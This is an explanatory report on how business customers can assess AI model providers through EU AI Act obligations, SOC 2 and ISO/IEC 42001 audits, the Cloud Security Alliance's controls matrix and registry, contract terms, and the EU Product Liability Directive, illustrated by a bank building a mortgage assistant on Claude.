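Lawyers quoted in the coverage doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. The objection is strongest for OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was used in the same test but was already on sale, so the objection is weaker there, at least if OpenAI was selling it in the EU. Once a model is on the market, Article 55 requires the provider to deal with systemic risks from the model's development as well as its use.

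The Commission may also be able to argue that some unreleased models must be documented. Its guidelines count a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others. A laboratory that relied on an unreleased model to run its customer service could therefore have to document it. An isolated hacking test fits that description less easily, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

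No fine or recall under the model rules appears to have followed by early December. The AI Office has limited means of checking what providers write. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). According to the law firm Sorainen (2026), procedural rules that the Commission adopted in July allow the Office to evaluate models through APIs. Evaluators using an API may find dangerous abilities that the provider left out of its documents, but they would need access to the servers to confirm which weights customers are using.

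## Audit reports and contracts: what a business customer receives

The EU's documentation rules set a minimum, and a large buyer will usually ask its supplier for more. Suppose a bank builds an assistant that answers customers' questions about mortgages. It uses Claude, first through Anthropic's own API and later through Amazon Bedrock. Before each launch, the bank's risk department assembles a file on the supplier:

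| Document | On Anthropic's API | On Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Audit report on security | Anthropic's SOC 2 Type II report | AWS's reports on the platform, and Anthropic's on the company that made the model |
| Certificate for AI management | Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Anthropic's and AWS's |
| Account of the model's tests | Anthropic's system card | The same system card |
| Contract | Anthropic's terms | AWS's terms, and Anthropic's for the model |
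| Notice that a model is retiring | An email from Anthropic | The bank has to check which dates apply |

Anthropic lets business customers request its audit documents through an online portal. It also holds an ISO 27001 certificate, which covers information security in general.

A Bedrock customer receives more documents, but there is a gap between what the two companies cover. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* disclaim responsibility for cloud platforms that other companies run, and AWS's auditors examine AWS. If a fault in Anthropic's software reached Bedrock, as the routing error did in 2025, both companies' reports could be accurate and still omit it.

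The bank should also read the clause on "Covered Models", a label Anthropic can attach to particular models. Anthropic may keep and review what customers send to these models, even if it has promised not to retain a customer's data. The clause also applies to Bedrock, although AWS had stopped sharing such traffic with model providers by November. A bank that handles mortgage applications should ask AWS to confirm its current practice in writing.

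### What a SOC 2 report covers

A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls. The company describes its system and lists its controls, and the accountants assess them against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly six to twelve months.

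Anthropic requires a second person to approve access to the model weights. To test this rule, an auditor might choose 25 access requests from the past year and check each for the second approval. If one is missing, the auditor records an exception in the report, which a customer such as a bank can read along with the company's explanation. This is much better evidence than a statement on the company's website, because someone outside the company checked the records.

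The value of a SOC 2 Type II report depends on what the company put in scope. The report could cover customer accounts and office laptops but leave out the servers that hold the model's weights. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors of model providers to confirm that the scope includes training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. A business customer can check for these in the report's description of the system.

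The customer should also check which criteria the company chose for the audit. Security is compulsory, but "processing integrity", which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, is optional. It is the criterion closest to the duty to serve the promised model. Without it, Anthropic could receive a clean report for a year in which a router sent requests to the wrong servers.

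A company may also leave its suppliers' controls out of its report and expect the reader to get the suppliers' own reports. Anthropic runs Claude partly on other companies' computers, so the bank may need a second report even if it uses Anthropic's API directly. The report covers a period that has already ended. If the bank signs in December and the audit period ended in June, the bank has no audit evidence for the six months in between.

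### What ISO/IEC 42001 covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how a company manages its AI work. It came out in December 2023 and requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems, according to CEPA, a policy research centre. Private firms carry out the audits, not the organisations that wrote the standard, and a 2025 standard sets requirements for the auditors. AWS, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold the certificate, though for at least some of them it covers only parts of their AI operations.

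The certificate covers how a company manages risk, not the model itself. A company could follow its risk procedure perfectly, decide that a model's tendency to invent interest rates was acceptable, and release the model. The auditor would check that the company had assessed the risk, recorded the decision and put someone in charge of it, but would mostly not judge whether the decision was wise.

The certificate also does not prove compliance with the EU's AI Act. If the bank used Claude to decide who gets a mortgage, its system would probably count as high-risk once the Act's high-risk rules apply. In July 2026, European standards bodies published a separate standard for the quality controls of companies that provide such systems. Once the European Commission recognises that standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, whereas following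 ISO/IEC 42001 carries no such presumption.

Unlike these documents, the system card is about a particular model, and no auditor has to sign it. The bank therefore has outside evidence about the company's procedures, but its evidence about the model comes from the company itself.

### The AI Controls Matrix and its questionnaire

The Cloud Security Alliance tries to bring these pieces together in its AI Controls Matrix, which has 247 controls in 18 groups (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The model security group has 13 controls, including the two requirements mentioned earlier for checking hashes and signatures. A companion questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, has 320 questions.

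The matrix assigns controls to five roles, which the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines. They fit the bank like this:

| Role | What it does | On Anthropic's API | On Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes models | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Orchestrated service provider | Runs the AI platform that makes models available to businesses | Anthropic | AWS |
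| Cloud service provider | Supplies the underlying infrastructure | Anthropic or a cloud company it rents from | AWS |
| Application provider | Builds the product for end users | The bank | The bank |
| AI customer | Uses AI services in its own organisation | The bank | The bank |

This is close to CoSAI's division, but it usefully adds guidelines for each role and matching guidelines for auditors. By Bregkou's count, ISO/IEC 42001 fully matches 145 of the matrix's 247 controls, partly matches 97 and misses five. A bank that has only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could therefore have follow-up questions on about 100 controls.

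Companies can publish their answers in the Alliance's STAR Registry, a public list of security assessments. Its programme for AI, STAR for AI, has two levels:

- **Level 1** is a self-assessment. The company fills in the AI-CAIQ and publishes it. It can also submit the answers to an automated checker called Valid-AI-ted and display a badge if they pass.
- **Level 2** adds an outside audit. The company needs an ISO 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 assessment, together with a questionnaire that has passed the automated check.

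Level 2 may be weaker than it looks. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched it, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a passing score from the checker, software that rated the company's answers for completeness, clarity and "governance maturity". The outside auditor had examined the management system, not the answers, so an answer about stored weights, for example, might have passed without anyone outside the company testing it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* now describes the matrix's extra controls on this route as "implemented and assessed", and the bank should ask who assessed them.

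### What the four companies have filed

The bank will find little about Claude in the registry. At the start of December 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) showed only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate dated 21 October 2025, with no questionnaire from Anthropic. The Alliance displays such certificates alongside its own assessments but does not count them as a STAR level.

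OpenAI filed the Cloud Security Alliance's older questionnaire for cloud services in June 2025, but not the one for AI. By August 2026, the Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) marked that filing "Deprecated" because OpenAI had not updated it in time. The Alliance adds that this does not necessarily indicate non-compliance. In November, its *Listings for OpenAI* still showed only the cloud questionnaire.

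Google had more in the STAR registry, but all of it covered cloud computing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Google Cloud Platform* (2017) records that Google Cloud renewed its cloud questionnaire in June 2026 and holds two outside assessments at the second level of the cloud programme. In August, none of the services in the Alliance's *Listings for Google* had an entry under STAR for AI.

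Only Microsoft had filed the AI questionnaire, for its office software Microsoft 365, which includes the Copilot assistant. That product reached Level 2 in November 2025. Microsoft presents the filing as a matter of transparency in *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Vaiti, 2025), and customers can read the answers. But the Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Microsoft* showed only cloud assessments for Azure, where businesses rent OpenAI's models. Microsoft does have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers those models on Azure.

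The bank therefore cannot compare the four companies' answers to the same 320 questions. It could send the questionnaire to Anthropic, and would probably get a reply if its budget were large enough. The travel agency might not get one, so providers have a good reason to publish one set of answers for everybody.

### Notice, retirement and service quality

Unlike a certificate, a contract gives the bank a legal claim if the provider breaks a promise. The AI companies' standard contracts contain fewer promises than their websites do.

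Anthropic's documentation describes each model ID as a fixed snapshot. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. Companies that build on these models then have to warn their own customers. For example, Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told users of Make's automation software that anything they had built on Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 would stop working on that date.

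The bank probably could not enforce either statement. A clause in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limits the agreement to the terms and the documents they incorporate. It lists several of these documents, including the usage policy and the pricing page, but not the pages on model versions and retirement. Anthropic can also end the contract with 30 days' notice, half the notice it gives before retiring a single model. Neither period is long enough if the bank needs three months to test a replacement.

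Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and "as available", and its terms expressly disclaim any promise that it will be accurate or uninterrupted. The terms set no uptime figure and do not require Anthropic to announce changes to a model, router or safety filter. The 2025 faults could have made the bank's assistant worse for a month without Anthropic breaching the contract.

OpenAI promised somewhat more in its services agreement of May 2025. If an update materially reduced what the service could do, OpenAI would email the customer, who could then end the agreement by giving notice. OpenAI also warranted that the service would match its documentation in all material respects. If that documentation described a pinned version as fixed and OpenAI used another model to answer, the customer could have argued that OpenAI breached the warranty. OpenAI could reply that its documentation also disclosed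 the rerouting. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists a newer version of the agreement dated 1 December 2025, so a new customer should check whether it still contains these promises.

Customers who use a model through Google or another cloud company have to check which retirement dates apply on that platform, and Anthropic warns them not to rely on its emails for this. When the bank moves to Bedrock, it needs to assign someone to look up the dates.

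### Copyright claims and the limit on everything else

The most generous promises concern copyright. Anthropic gives paying business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's legal costs or losses. If a third party claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property, Anthropic promises to defend the customer and pay any resulting judgment or approved settlement. The indemnity explicitly covers claims about the data used to train the model, so it would apply if a novelist sued the bank over books in Claude's training set.

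Anthropic's exclusions include claims that arise from:

- the customer's own input, or changes the customer made to the output;
- combining Claude or its output with technology or content from elsewhere;
- a use that the customer knew, or should have known, was infringing;
- a patented invention that appears in an answer, or the use of an answer as a trademark.

The second exclusion could affect the bank, whose assistant combines Claude with the bank's own documents and software. It applies only to the extent that a claim arises from the combination, so it should not exclude a claim about Claude's training data alone.

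OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, offer API customers a similar indemnity for output. OpenAI also excludes customers who switched off or ignored relevant filters, citations or safety features. Google announced in October 2023 that it would cover copyright claims over both its training data and the output of its generative AI services. Anthropic extended its indemnity to Bedrock soon after introducing it for API customers in January 2024, according to a company announcement quoted in Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification*. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI indemnifies customers for beta features, so a bank that adopts a preview feature may not have this protection for it.

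For most other losses, the contracts set a low ceiling:

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum the customer can recover | Fees from the previous 12 months | Payments from the 12 months before the event |
| Does the maximum apply to the copyright indemnity? | No | No |
| Does it apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct? | Yes, as far as the law permits | No |
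| Can the customer recover lost profits? | No | Only in certain cases, such as a breach of confidentiality |
| Where do disputes go? | Arbitration | Arbitration |

The newer OpenAI text appears to keep the same 12-month maximum, according to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

Suppose the bank pays Anthropic $500,000 a year and its assistant quotes the wrong early-repayment fee to 4,000 customers. The bank refunds each of them $600, or $2.4 million in total. To recover any of that from Anthropic, the bank would first have to identify a promise that Anthropic had broken, which is difficult when the service is provided "as is". Even then, it could recover at most $500,000, and perhaps nothing, because Anthropic also excludes indirect losses.

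A liability ceiling is defensible because Anthropic cannot know whether a customer will use Claude to write birthday messages or to quote mortgage fees, and unlimited liability for both would make the service much more expensive. The bank also chose where to use the model, and could have had its software take the mortgage fee from a database. But a ceiling based on what the customer pays gives the provider little financial reason to prevent rare and expensive failures, particularly for small customers. Because private arbitration replaces a public trial, other customers may never learn about the failure.

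These are standard terms, and Anthropic allows changes that both sides sign. The bank should use its size to ask for longer notice of model retirements, an uptime commitment, notice of any change in which model answers its requests, and credits for requests that went to the wrong model. The travel agency will probably have to accept the standard terms.

### What injured consumers gain in December 2026

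A contract between the bank and Anthropic does not bind the bank's customers. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026 and gives people a claim for harm caused by defective products that reach the market after that date. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive covers software, including AI and software that people use over the internet.

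An injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. This is hard when the evidence is on a company's servers, so the directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

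The injured person can claim against the maker of the finished product and, if a component was defective, against the maker of the component. For the mortgage assistant, these could be the bank and Anthropic. A company also remains liable for defects that arise later from software updates under its control, so it could be liable for a faulty change to a router or filter even if the weights stayed the same. No contract term can remove these rights, and there is no cap on compensation.

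The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. Someone who chose the wrong mortgage because of a wrong answer would have to rely on other law, such as the bank's duties under its contract with the customer. But if the bank's app used Claude to organise a customer's documents and destroyed the only copies of family photographs, the directive could apply.

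Companies cannot use the product liability directive to recover their own losses. If a bank compensates an injured customer and the fault was in Claude, the directive lets the bank seek repayment from Anthropic under national law. Their contract may limit that repayment, because Anthropic's liability cap of 12 months' fees expressly covers strict product liability. The bank could therefore compensate the customer in full but recover only part of the money from Anthropic. A bank that puts a model in a consumer product should negotiate an exception to the cap for such claims before launch.

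### Do auditors examine the right thing?

The case for certificates is strongest when customers cannot inspect a provider themselves. Thousands of businesses use Claude, and Anthropic could not let each of them interview its engineers. One auditor can examine the records for all of them and return the next year to check whether the company fixed any problems. Certificates also work where laws are slow or absent. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that standards gave Synthesia a structure for managing AI risks, whereas it is hard for rigid laws to keep up with the technology.

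The objection is that auditors examine procedures, while the customer is buying answers from a model. Anthropic's record gives this some support. Its biological-weapons filters were off on contractors' platforms for a period that ended in April 2026, and it held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for at least the last five months of that period. The auditors may have done nothing wrong, since the platforms could have been outside their scope and no auditor checks every setting. But a customer who took the certificate as proof that the safeguards were running would have been mistaken.

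Certificates could still be more informative, because a provider can make almost any check a control that an auditor tests. If Anthropic included signature checks at model loading and live tests of its servers among its controls, a SOC 2 auditor could sample the records of both. The auditor would still be examining procedures, but these would directly concern which model the bank's customers are using and how well it is running. The bank can ask for such controls when it negotiates and look for them in the next report.

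For now, this is the best evidence that a business customer can expect for each of the provider's five duties:

| Duty | Document that covers it | Who vouches for it | Can the customer check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data governance | Public training-data summary, backed by the copyright indemnity | The provider | Barely: it can look for particular websites but not particular books |
| Testing before release | System card | The provider, with outside evaluators for some tests | Partly: it can run its own tests on the released model |
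| Protection of stored weights | SOC 2 Type II report and ISO 27001 certificate, if the weights are in scope | An outside auditor | No: it can read the auditor's results but not repeat the tests |
| Signed model files | Signature file, if the provider ships the weights and signs them | The signer | Yes for a downloaded model, no for a hosted one |
| Serving the promised model | Model name in each response, and the documentation on pinned versions | The host | Weakly: it can compare answers over time or between hosts |
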